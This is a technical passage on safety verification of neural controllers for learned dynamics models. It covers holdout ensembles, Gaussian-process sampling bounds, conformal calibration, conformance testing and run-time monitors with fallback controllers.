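For verification, the simplest version is to train, say, 64 networks, develop the controller on five of them and verify it against the other 59. If all 59 checks succeed, the 5% limit holds however the controller was produced. At CROWN-Reach's speed on the benchmark quadrotor, the 59 checks would take about 57 hours on one machine. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) applies the same idea to reachable sets, estimating a set from one batch of samples and bounding the risk from the number of misses in a second batch. The resulting bounds were considerably tighter than scenario bounds computed after the fact, and the method works for any kind of estimator, including neural networks.

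A held-out member can be used for only one test. If the controller fails against it and the engineer adds it to the training set, she needs a new member to replace it. Repeated attempts also increase the chance of a false pass. If ten bad controllers were each tested on a fresh batch of 59 members, the chance that at least one would pass could be up to 40%. To keep the total chance within 5% over ten attempts, she can allow each attempt 0.5%, which raises the batch size from 59 to 104.

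Held-out members show whether the controller depends on particular random seeds, but they were trained on the same recordings as the training members. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports simulations in which a decision policy was optimized using a predictive model and then evaluated with models trained on resampled data. For one type of linear regression, the resampled models overstated the policy's value as much as the original model did. For a controller, new recordings of the real plant under its control would guard against this kind of error.

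### Drawing models until one is close to the truth

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, prove a result that applies to the true plant. They calculate how many models an engineer must sample for at least one to be close to the true plant everywhere, without treating the true plant as a random draw.

The plant is partly known,

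$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + B\,\big(g^*(x_k,u_k) + w_k\big),$$

where $f$ now stands for the known equations, $g^*$ is the unknown part, $B$ is a known matrix and $w_k$ is noise. They model $g^*$ with a Gaussian process, whose kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related, and draw $N$ functions from the posterior. Their Theorem 1 says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least one of these functions is within $\varepsilon$ of $g^*$ at every state and input if

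$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(\delta/2)}{\log\big(1 - e^{-(C_D + \phi(\varepsilon))}\big)} .$$

The formula comes from the same calculation as the pass-counting bound. Suppose one draw lands within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $q$. Then all $N$ draws miss with probability at most $(1-q)^N$, and requiring this to be at most $\delta/2$ gives the formula. Prajapat and colleagues contribute the value $q = e^{-(C_D+\phi(\varepsilon))}$.

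By definition, $e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}$ is the probability that a draw from the prior stays within $\varepsilon$ of zero everywhere. A draw from the posterior is at least as likely to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior mean everywhere, because data only concentrate the draws.

The term $C_D$ accounts for the truth, $g^*$, not being at the posterior mean. It is an upper limit on half the squared distance between the two, with distance defined by the posterior's kernel. The engineer can compute it from the data and one assumed constant. With random noise, the limit holds only with probability $1-\delta/2$, and the other half of $\delta$ covers the chance that it fails. If the noise has a known bound, the limit is certain to hold and $\delta/2$ in the formula becomes $\delta$.

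An example with one unknown number shows how the terms combine. Suppose the posterior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the true value is 2, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A draw lands within 0.1 of the mean with probability 0.080. The probability of landing within 0.1 of the true value is at least $e^{-2^2/2} = 0.135$ times this, which gives $q = 0.0108$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the formula requires 489 draws, compared with 64 if the true value were 0.

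#### What the theorem assumes

The assumed constant is a bound on the norm of $g^*$ in the kernel's function space. This norm measures how complicated a function is by the kernel's standards, and a function that changes sharply over short distances has a large norm. The engineer must know that $g^*$ belongs to the space and that its norm is at most some number $B_g$. Prajapat and colleagues contrast this with scenario methods, which need the truth and the samples to come from the same distribution. (The sampled functions themselves almost surely lie outside the space, which does no harm because the theorem only needs their values to be close.)

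The assumption is weaker than assuming the prior is correct, but the data can't confirm it. For the usual kernels, the space contains only continuous functions, so it excludes a plant whose next state jumps when a foot hits the ground. If the engineer sets $B_g$ too low, $C_D$ is too small and the formula gives too few samples.

The required number of draws also climbs steeply as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the bound on $\phi$ grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{m/\nu}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $\nu$ is a smoothness parameter. With six inputs and $\nu = 3$, halving the tolerance quadruples the bound. If the bound started at 5, the number of draws would rise from the order of $e^5 \approx 150$ to $e^{20}$, almost half a billion. For the squared-exponential kernel, which produces very smooth functions, the number of draws grows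 more slowly, but still faster than any power of $1/\varepsilon$.

#### From samples to a safe controller

Each sampled function governs a whole run, as in the fixed-member set, because the plant's unknown part does not change from step to step. Prajapat and colleagues put a tube around each run, wide enough to cover the accumulated effect of the leftover error $\varepsilon$ and the noise. The union of the $N$ tubes contains the true run at every step with probability at least $1-\delta$. Only the small leftover error must be treated as if it could change at every step, so the set stays much tighter than one that lets the full uncertainty vary. The theorem covers a given sequence of inputs. The argument also works for a fixed neural controller if the engineer sizes the tubes by how fast the closed loop can spread nearby states apart.

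Prajapat and colleagues' own controller plans one input sequence that keeps all the tubes safe, applies the first input and plans again. Before each new plan, it measures the new state, recomputes each sample's run from there, and discards any sample whose new run differs from its previous prediction by more than an $\varepsilon$-close sample's could. The close sample is never discarded, and the removals let them prove that the planner always has a safe plan. This avoids the veto problem, since only measurements can remove a model.

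They tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a car makes an evasive lane change over 51 steps of 0.06 seconds, and the unknown part depends on the car's heading and steering angle. They trained the Gaussian process on 45 noise-free points and, at $\delta = 0.01$, drew 200, 20,000 and 20 million functions from it. Drawing more functions tightened the reachable set, eventually enough for the manoeuvre to stay on the track. Beyond a certain number, extra samples reduced $\varepsilon$ very little. An earlier method that passes ellipsoids from step to step produced sets that grew exponentially and were extremely loose after 14 steps.

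The second simulation, balancing a pendulum upright, needed far fewer samples. With 36 data points, a tolerance of 0.002 and $\delta = 0.001$, the formula gave $N = 70$, which means each draw had about a 9% chance of being close enough. The controller stabilized the pendulum and respected its speed limit, but one round of optimization took about 105 milliseconds, much longer than the 15 milliseconds between the simulated pendulum's inputs.

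Both simulations estimated $\phi(\varepsilon)$ by counting how many sampled functions stayed near the mean, so the sample counts depend on an estimate rather than a proved value. The unknown functions were also smooth combinations of sines and cosines, which suit the squared-exponential kernel well.

### What is missing for trained networks

To use the same argument with a deep ensemble, an engineer would need a lower bound $q$ on the probability that a training run produces a network within $\varepsilon$ of the true plant everywhere. No such bound is known. If $q$ were 10%, she would need 29 networks to be 95% confident that at least one is close. At 1% she would need 299, and at one in a million about three million. If every run shares a bias larger than $\varepsilon$, $q$ is zero and no number is enough. She can't estimate $q$ by counting close networks, because she would have to know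 the true plant to recognize them.

In the infinite-width limit, the modified ensembles of He and colleagues are exact posterior samples, so the theorem of Prajapat and colleagues should apply, with the kernel implied by the architecture and a matching norm bound. Networks small enough for verifiers to handle are far from that limit, and nobody has bounded the difference.

### Sampling states and sampling plants

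Some engineers skip the verifier and estimate the reachable set by simulating from many random starting states. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) points out that such methods give a probabilistic guarantee about the portion of the reachable set they capture, whereas model-based methods cover all of it. An estimate that misses only 1% of the probability may still miss a thin spike that reaches far into the unsafe region. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, therefore ask for accuracy in distance and work out what achieving it takes. Every reachable state must lie within $r$ of the estimate, and every point of the estimate must lie within $r$ of the reachable set.

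For $n$ state variables, a horizon $T$ and dynamics with Lipschitz constant $L$, Liu and colleagues prove that any estimator based on independent random samples needs, in the worst case, a number of simulations that grows like $(e^{LT}/r)^n$. They also prove that this many are enough, up to logarithmic factors and under conditions on the shape of the starting set, if the estimate contains every sampled endpoint and does not extend too far outside. For $LT = 1$, a tolerance $r$ of one tenth of the starting set's radius and a 5% chance of error, their lower bound is about 39,000 simulations with 4 state variables and about 46 trillion with 12.

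They saw a milder form of this on simulated robot arms under a fixed tracking controller. Going by their fitted curves, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples for the arm with 4 state variables and about 65 times as many for the arm with 8. Choosing the starting states adversarially, to look for extreme endpoints, reduced these factors to about 7 and 23, which still increase with dimension.

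For each member of the ensemble, a verifier covers all the starting states at once, so the engineer samples only the plants. Fifty-nine passes limit the probability that the controller will fail on a new member, but not how far the drone would then go outside the safe set. It might barely leave the set, or it might hit a wall.

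## What remains guaranteed when the true plant lies outside the ensemble

For a drone with six accelerations to learn, the hull of five members' predictions almost never contains the true next state, so a proof against the hull alone rarely transfers to the drone. The proof covers only the learned models unless the engineer knows a limit on how far the true plant lies outside the hull, called the model error bound ε, and builds it into the proof.

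### A true plant close to one member

Write $g^*$ for the closed loop of the controller and the true plant. Suppose that one member's loop $g_i$ predicts the next state to within ε everywhere in a region:

$$\|g^*(x) - g_i(x)\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Start both loops from the same state, and let $e_k$ be the distance between the true state $x^*_k$ and the member's state $x_k$ after $k$ steps. Then

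$$e_{k+1} = \|g^*(x^*_k) - g_i(x_k)\| \le \|g^*(x^*_k) - g_i(x^*_k)\| + \|g_i(x^*_k) - g_i(x_k)\| \le \varepsilon + L\,e_k .$$

Each step adds a new error of at most ε. It also stretches the old error by at most $L$, the Lipschitz constant of the member's loop, which is the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. Since $e_0 = 0$, applying the inequality $K$ times gives

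$$e_K \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{K-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^K - 1}{L - 1},$$

or $K\varepsilon$ if $L = 1$. The table shows this limit for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Lipschitz constant | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 11.6 |

The safety margin has to be at least as large as this error. Suppose a pole angle of 0.5 radians is unsafe and the verifier shows that every member's runs stay within 0.3 radians, leaving a margin of 0.2. With $L = 0.9$ the error never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L) = 0.1$, so the true pole stays safe for as long as the members do. With $L = 1.1$ the margin is enough for 11 steps, and after 20 steps the possible error exceeds the 0.5 radian limit itself. In general, the verifier has to show that every member's reachable set at step $k$ stays at least $e_k$ away from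 the unsafe set. The bound $\varepsilon$ must also hold wherever the true run can go, so the region where it holds has to include the reachable sets enlarged by the margin.

The formula can't be improved without more information about the loop. A member $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k$ and a plant $x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + 0.01$, both started at zero, are 0.57 apart after 20 steps, which is the most the formula allows. But for some loops the formula is very loose. The matrix $A_1$ from the two-member example eventually halves the state at every step, but it can stretch a vector by a factor of 2.118 in a single step. With $L = 2.118$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula allows an error of about 29,500 after 20 steps. Adding up how much each power of $A_1$ can stretch an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.092.

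A verifier can avoid most of this looseness by treating the model error as a disturbance. It checks the loop $x_{k+1} = g_i(x_k) + w_k$ for every $w_k$ of length at most ε, so it tracks the loop's actual effect on each error.

### A true plant close to the hull

If no single member stays close to the plant for a whole run, a weaker assumption may still hold: at every state, the true next state lies within ε of some blend of the members' predictions. To cover such a plant over a fixed horizon, the verifier adds a ball of radius ε to the set at every step:

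$$S_{k+1} = \mathrm{conv}\Big(\bigcup_i g_i(S_k)\Big) \oplus B_\varepsilon ,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding every point of the ball $B_\varepsilon$ to every point of the set. If the sets are boxes, this widens each side by ε in both directions. The added error still grows with the horizon, much as in the table.

A barrier certificate removes the dependence on the horizon. Let $L_h$ be the most that $h$ can change per unit of distance, and require that at every state with $h(x) \ge 0$, every blend $y$ of the members' predictions satisfies

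$$h(y) \ge L_h\,\varepsilon .$$

The true next state is within $\varepsilon$ of some such $y$, so its $h$ is at least $L_h\varepsilon - L_h\varepsilon = 0$. The true plant therefore stays in the set $h \ge 0$ at every future step. Errors do not build up because each check starts from the plant's actual state and does not compare two runs. This guarantee requires the error bound to hold on the whole set $h \ge 0$.

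The one-dimensional ensemble from the first section, with learned coefficients from 1.1 to 1.9 and the controller $u = -x$, illustrates this margin. On the interval $[-1,1]$, with $h(x) = 1 - |x|$ and $L_h = 1$, the worst member sends the state to 0.9, so $h$ is at least 0.1 after every step. The certificate therefore holds for any ε up to 0.1. That covers true coefficients up to 2.0, where the loop stops shrinking the state. The example's true coefficient of 2.3 is 0.4 from the hull, and no correct certificate could cover it.

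If the engineer checks members one at a time and uses the earlier curvature margin to cover their blends, she adds that margin to $L_h\varepsilon$. With a curvature margin of 0.0025 and $L_h\varepsilon = 0.01$, each member's next state must satisfy $h \ge 0.0125$.

In continuous time the error concerns the velocity. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, require

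$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\mu(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)) + L_h\,\varepsilon(x,u),$$

where $\mu$ is the model's predicted velocity and $\varepsilon(x,u)$ limits its error at that state and input. The error can push $h$ down by at most $L_h\varepsilon$ per second, and the extra term pays for it in advance. Because ε may vary from state to state, the margin can be small near the data and large elsewhere. If it is too large, no input satisfies the condition, and the engineer has no certificate there.

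### No known error bound

Without a value for ε, the proof applies only to the $M$ networks. It is still evidence about the plant, as a passed test is, because the controller could have failed against models that fit the recordings and didn't. But the proof doesn't cover any behavior of the plant that the models lack, such as the extra drag at high speed in the earlier example.

The engineer can make such a proof more useful by computing the largest ε for which it holds, which is 0.1 in the one-dimensional example. The proof then shows that the controller is safe if the plant stays within 0.1 of the hull throughout $[-1,1]$. A single recorded error of 0.15 in that region would refute this condition. A thousand recorded errors below 0.1 would support it but couldn't establish it for the states in between, unless the engineer adds an assumption that links recorded states to unrecorded ones.

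### Error bounds from smoothness

A limit on how fast the plant's behavior can change provides such a link. Suppose the member's prediction is within $r$ of the outcome at every recording, and let $L^*$ and $L$ be the Lipschitz constants of the true loop and the member's loop. Moving away from a recorded state by a distance $\delta$ changes the two next states by at most $L^*\delta$ and $L\delta$, so the error there is at most

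$$\varepsilon = r + (L^* + L)\,\delta .$$

With $r = 0.002$ and constants that add up to 4, an ε of 0.01 requires a recording within 0.002 of every state. If each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, that takes 500 recordings for one variable and 62.5 billion for the four variables of a cart-pole. Even if the cart-pole could visit the required states in order, collecting 100 recordings per second would take about 20 years.

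The engineer also doesn't know the constant $L^*$, which is a property of the plant. The steepest slope between any two recordings is only a lower bound on it, and a plant whose velocity jumps at an impact has no finite $L^*$.

Ataei and colleagues build a bound of this kind into the network's design. Each input coordinate passes through its own small network, and training limits how much that network can stretch its input. A layer of splines, with support points taken from the training data, turns the summed results into a prediction. The worst-case error is small near the support points and grows with the distance to the nearest one, a property that ensembles lack. An engineer could use this error bound directly as the $\varepsilon(x)$ in a barrier condition.

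The guarantee holds if the Lipschitz constants are right. An earlier version of the method had no principled way to divide the constant among the layers, and the real error exceeded the supposed worst case in up to 8.2% of cases. The new version eliminated those violations in the experiments. In a control task with several agents, its better error bound lowered the average collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1% but did not make the task safe.

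Capone and colleagues get their bound from a Gaussian process instead. They start from a rough model, which could be an ensemble member, and fit the process to the difference between that model and the measured velocities. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in each coordinate is at most $\beta\,\sigma(x,u)$ at every state and input, where $\sigma$ is the process's standard deviation there and

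$$\beta = B + \sigma_n\sqrt{2\big(\gamma + 1 + \ln(n/\delta)\big)} .$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the size of the measurement noise, $n$ is the number of state variables, and $\gamma$ measures how much the recordings can reveal about the function. With $B = 2$, $\sigma_n = 0.1$, $\gamma = 5$, $n = 4$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the factor $\beta$ is about 2.5. Most of it comes from $B$, the assumed limit on how complicated the unknown function is. Prajapat and colleagues needed the same kind of assumption for their sampled models. A proof justifies $\beta$, unlike the three standard deviations of a deep ensemble, but the proof fails if $B$ is too low.

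### Error bounds from calibration data

Conformal prediction replaces smoothness assumptions with statistics. The engineer sets aside $n$ recordings that played no part in training and computes the model's error on each:

$$s_i = \|x'_i - \hat f(x_i,u_i)\| ,$$

where $x'_i$ is the recorded next state. She sorts the errors and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ from the bottom as her bound $\hat q$. With 1,000 recordings and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 901st smallest. If a new recording comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the order, so it is at most $\hat q$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The result needs no assumption about the plant or the network. It does need the new recording to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change their joint distribution.

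The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new recordings. For a particular calibration set of 1,000, the actual coverage usually falls between 88% and 92%.

#### From one step to a whole run

Safety depends on all steps of a run, and errors at neighbouring steps are closely related, so the engineer calibrates on whole runs. One option is to split the allowed failure probability evenly, with $\alpha/K$ for each of $K$ steps, but this requires many calibration runs. For 50 steps, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 calibration runs, the bound at each step is the second-largest calibration error at that step. With more than 100 steps, the bound would have to be the 1,001st smallest of 1,000 errors, so no finite bound exists. The other option is to score each run by its largest weighted step error and take one quantile of those scores.

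Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use both options. They train a dynamics network and a controller together, and calibrate how far the true state can be from the network's prediction after each number of steps. Around each predicted state they draw a ball of the calibrated radius, then check whether any ball touches the unsafe set. They repeat the check from $N$ random starting states. If a share $v$ of these starts passes, their theorem bounds the probability of a safe run by

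$$\Big(v - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta) .$$

The subtracted term accounts for sampling only $N$ starts. Ma and colleagues use 1,000 calibration runs, 2,000 verification runs, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With these values, the formula gives at most 83%, even if all 2,000 starts pass.

The experiments covered seven simulated settings, including a cart-pole, a lane-following car and drones. On the cart-pole, none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the method's controller kept a high one through at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). On the drones, two comparison methods had guarantees of similar length, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place. The two ways of calibrating whole runs gave nearly the same results in most settings. The method's controllers also rarely broke the rules over horizons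 much longer than the verified ones, although other methods earned more reward in several tasks.

The theorem assumes that the calibrated bounds hold with probability $1-\alpha$ from every fixed starting state, but standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states. An average of 90% could mean that the bounds hold nine times in ten from each start, or that they always hold from 90% of the starts and never from the rest. If they never hold from some starts, those starts might all be among the ones that passed. Subtracting $\alpha$ in the theorem's formula, instead of multiplying by $1-\alpha$, accounts for this possibility. When all starts pass, the subtraction barely lowers the guarantee. When only 20% pass, it lowers the guarantee from 14.5% to about 7%.

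Counting safe runs is a simpler alternative. Calibration already requires 1,000 runs of the true plant under the controller. If all of them are safe, the pass-counting bound from the previous section limits the chance of an unsafe run to 0.3% at 95% confidence, a far stronger guarantee than 83%. Calibrated sets are still useful because the engineer can check them against an unsafe set that she defines after collecting the data, and she can train a controller to keep them small.

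#### When the controller moves the plant elsewhere

Calibration data come from the states that some controller visited. Suppose 95% of the recorded steps were slow motion, with errors below 0.01, and 5% were fast motion, with errors around 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound is below 0.01, which is correct for that mixture. A new controller that moves fast half of the time would exceed the bound on more than half of its steps, although neither the model nor the plant has changed. Every retraining of the controller can shift the mixture, so the engineer has to calibrate again on runs of the final controller. Using a single bound for all states can also leave the safe set empty, as happened with Wang and colleagues' conformal baseline.

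*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) shows the same shift inside one system. It studies a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. The ordinary controller ignores the other vehicles. Five networks, trained from different starting weights, each estimate how safe the car could remain if that network's own learned safe controller took over. The networks predict safety values rather than next states, but they disagree for the same reason that dynamics models do.

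For each network, Tabbara and colleagues compared the network's estimate with what its safe controller achieved from 10,000 calibration states, then subtracted the conformal quantile of the overestimates from the estimate. The ordinary controller keeps running as long as at least one corrected estimate is positive. Otherwise, the safe controller with the highest corrected estimate takes over. The member-by-member check works the opposite way, since failing for a single member is enough to reject the controller.

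The table gives the share of 50 test runs that ended in a collision or left the road, at $\alpha = 0.06$.

| Controller | Violations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 46% |
| With the worst single filter | 22% |
| With the best single filter | 2% |
| With all five, choosing again at every step | 4% |
| With all five, keeping the first choice | 6% |

The ensemble came close to its best member without anyone needing to know which member that was. The gap between 2% and 4% is one run, too small to tell them apart. But the calibration guarantee does not cover the ensemble's choice. Each corrected estimate has up to a 6% chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one of five is too high can reach 30%, and picking the highest estimate tends to select one of those.

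A smaller α should make a filter intervene earlier and so reduce violations, but the violation rate did not fall steadily. Tabbara and colleagues suggest this is because they did only fifty runs and because early intervention hands the car to the safe controller in states unlike those it was trained on. Their worst filter had the largest correction, 2.37 compared with 0.87 for the best, so it probably intervened too often. They also concede that the corrected switching rule differs from the rule that produced the calibration data.

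Their remedy is to run the finished system from fresh random starts and count failures. With $k$ failures in $N$ runs, the probability of a safe run follows a beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. If the ensemble's 50 test runs, two of which failed, were used this way, the safety probability would be above 88% with 95% confidence. This certifies the system that will actually run, but only for the simulator's starts and traffic, so the guarantee does not extend to a road with different traffic.

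### Conformance testing

Conformance testing reverses the usual order of modelling. The engineer keeps a simple model and enlarges its uncertainty until the model can reproduce everything the plant was recorded doing. Althoff and Dolan introduced the idea for reachable sets in 2012. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three versions:

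- Reachset conformance requires each output of the plant to lie in the model's reachable set for that time step. A proof that the model cannot reach an unsafe output then applies to the plant.
- Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce the whole sequence of outputs in a single run. Properties that link different times also transfer, such as "the robot slows down before it turns".
- Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the sequence of internal states as well, so the engineer has to measure them.

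The difference between the first two matters once a controller closes the loop. The overcorrecting loop from the section on switching shows this, with the plant $x_{k+1} = u_k + w_k$ and the controller $u = -0.8x$. In the model, the push $w$ stays at 1 or −1 for the whole run, while in the real plant it alternates between them. For any fixed input sequence, both can reach the same two states at each step, $u_k + 1$ and $u_k - 1$, so the model is reachset-conformant. But with the controller in the loop, the alternating push drives the real state far outside the range of the model's runs, as it did under switching.

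Trace conformance rules this out, since the model can't reproduce an alternating push. With reachset conformance, the engineer has to close the loop with sets, giving the controller at every step all the outputs in the plant's reachable set, whichever model run they came from. Here the set for the controller's input grows to allow the alternating run.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) state that connecting reachset-conformant component models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop gives a model that is also reachset conformant, so an engineer can identify each component from its own measurements. They demonstrate the approach on a test bench for car brakes. When a component changes, they immediately enlarge the uncertainty sets, then shrink them after new measurements,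 without rebuilding the model.

#### Finding the uncertainty

The 2026 method finds the uncertainty for all three versions with a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are linear. The engineer supplies the directions in which the model may be wrong, such as torque or sensor reading, and the program finds the smallest amount of uncertainty in each direction that lets the model reproduce every recorded run. For nonlinear models, it also adds uncertainty to cover the error of approximating the model by straight lines.

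The guarantee for a new run is the scenario bound from the previous section, where $d$ is the number of directions. A pendulum model with five directions needs 500 recorded runs for at least 95% coverage with confidence above $1 - 10^{-6}$, and about 1,160 for 98%. The engineer could apply the same idea to an ensemble by finding the smallest ε that puts every recorded transition within ε of the hull. Since ε is the only number she chooses, 59 independent runs are enough for 95% coverage at 95% confidence. The sample size is the number of runs because successive transitions in one run are not independent.

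Lützow and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives that set aside part of the data for conformal calibration. In 50 repetitions with 200 runs of a simulated quadrotor, their reachset-conformant models always covered at least 90% of unseen runs. One alternative fell short of 90% in up to 12 repetitions and the other in up to 16. The reachset-conformant models of the pendulum and the quadrotor reproduced no unseen output sequence from start to finish, while the trace-conformant models reproduced 97 to 98% with sets of almost the same size. Simulation conformance required larger sets, 1.67 times as large per output dimension for the quadrotor.

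They also used half-second windows of recordings from a real industrial arm with 12 state variables. The trace-conformant model reproduced about 98% of unseen windows. The recordings had been filtered to remove fast variations, so the guarantee covers the filtered signals. For the simulation-conformant models, the calculated error over several steps grew without limit, because the friction changes very steeply near zero velocity. A conformant model can therefore be too difficult for a verifier to use.

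As with conformal prediction, the guarantee requires new runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and Lützow and colleagues say that it does not hold when operating conditions change. If the program has no solution, this can show the engineer that the form of the model is wrong. In their pendulum example, if the model allows no error in how velocity changes the angle, a single recorded transition that violates this rule leaves the program without a solution, because no amount of uncertainty in the permitted directions can explain that transition.

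### Detecting an unexplained plant at run time

The same test can run while the controller operates. After each step, a monitor computes the distance from the measured state to the hull of the members' predictions from the previous state and input. For five members, this is a small optimization over five weights. If the distance is greater than ε, the true plant lies outside the set that the proof covers. To check the fixed-member assumption, the monitor keeps a list of the members consistent with every step so far, much as Prajapat and colleagues discard contradicted samples. If the list is empty, no single member fits the run, though a blend still might.

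One unexplained transition refutes the error bound, while a long record of explained transitions supports it only for the states in the record. Because the monitor compares the members' predictions with what the plant did, it can catch changes that the ensemble's spread cannot, such as a worn bearing. It can still miss small changes. Doubling the cart's friction coefficient of 0.0005 at a speed of 1 m/s changes the velocity by about 0.000005 m/s in one step of 0.01 seconds, which no ordinary sensor would register. If sensor noise can put readings of the new state off by $\nu$, the alarm threshold has to be $\varepsilon + \nu$ to avoid false alarms. A true deviation of up to $\varepsilon + 2\nu$ can then go unnoticed, so the barrier margin has to cover deviations of that size.

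#### What a fallback controller can promise

Up to the first unexplained transition, the proof holds, and the plant is still in the set $h \ge 0$. Suppose that transition misses the hull by a distance $d$ greater than ε. The certified blends all have $h \ge L_h\varepsilon$, so the new state has

$$h \ge -L_h\,(d - \varepsilon) .$$

With $L_h = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a miss of 0.05, $h$ is at least −0.04, so the plant is at worst slightly outside the certified set. If a fallback controller can keep the true plant safe from every state with $h \ge -c$, the combined system is safe as long as the first miss is no larger than $\varepsilon + c/L_h$. The engineer still needs to bound the error, but the bound can be much looser than $\varepsilon$ because it has to hold for only one step.

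The fallback needs a safety argument that does not rely on the models that have just failed. For a wheeled robot, braking may be enough, and the argument needs only a lower limit on the deceleration. At 2 m/s, a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² or more stops within 0.5 m, and each 0.02-second control step before the brakes act adds 0.04 m. The certified set therefore has to keep the robot more than half a metre from any wall. A drone or a balanced pole falls if its motors are switched off, so its fallback has to control the plant actively, which requires some knowledge of how the plant responds. If the engineer has verified the fallback only against the same ensemble, a transition that the ensemble can't explain undermines the proofs for both the neural controller and the fallback.

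#### Why the warning may come too late

The monitor detects an error only after the plant has moved. If a car drives onto ice, the first transition that no member explains may already put it outside the region where braking helps. For a robot arm, that first transition may be a collision with an object absent from the recordings. Plants that change gradually tend to fall slightly outside the hull before they fall far outside it, so the warning leaves time to act. A warning is least useful for sudden changes, which are also the changes that a smoothness assumption excludes.

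Capone and colleagues ask whether a controller can learn its way out of trouble without any fallback. Their controller uses the barrier condition with the margin for model error. When no input satisfies it, the controller picks the input that might raise $h$ the most if the model errors turned out favourably, measures the result and updates the model. They prove that, with high probability, some input satisfies the condition again before the plant reaches the edge of the safe set, if the measurements come fast enough. The engineer has to know a barrier function that works for the true plant and a limit on how fast the state can move. To fit $\Delta N$ measurements in before the edge, she divides the shortest possible time to the edge by $\Delta N$:

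$$\Delta t = \frac{h(x)}{L_h\,v_{\max}\,\Delta N},$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the largest speed of the state. With $h = 1$, $L_h = 1$, $v_{\max} = 10$ and 1,000 measurements, the interval is 0.0001 seconds.

In simulations with a sampling interval of 0.00001 seconds, a car that keeps its distance and a quadrotor near the ground both stayed safe. Some safe input was always available after about six seconds for the car and about two for the quadrotor. At a lower sampling rate, some of 100 simulations from random starts became unsafe, though fewer than with random exploratory inputs. A robot that measures its state every 0.02 seconds takes one measurement for every 2,000 in the first simulations.
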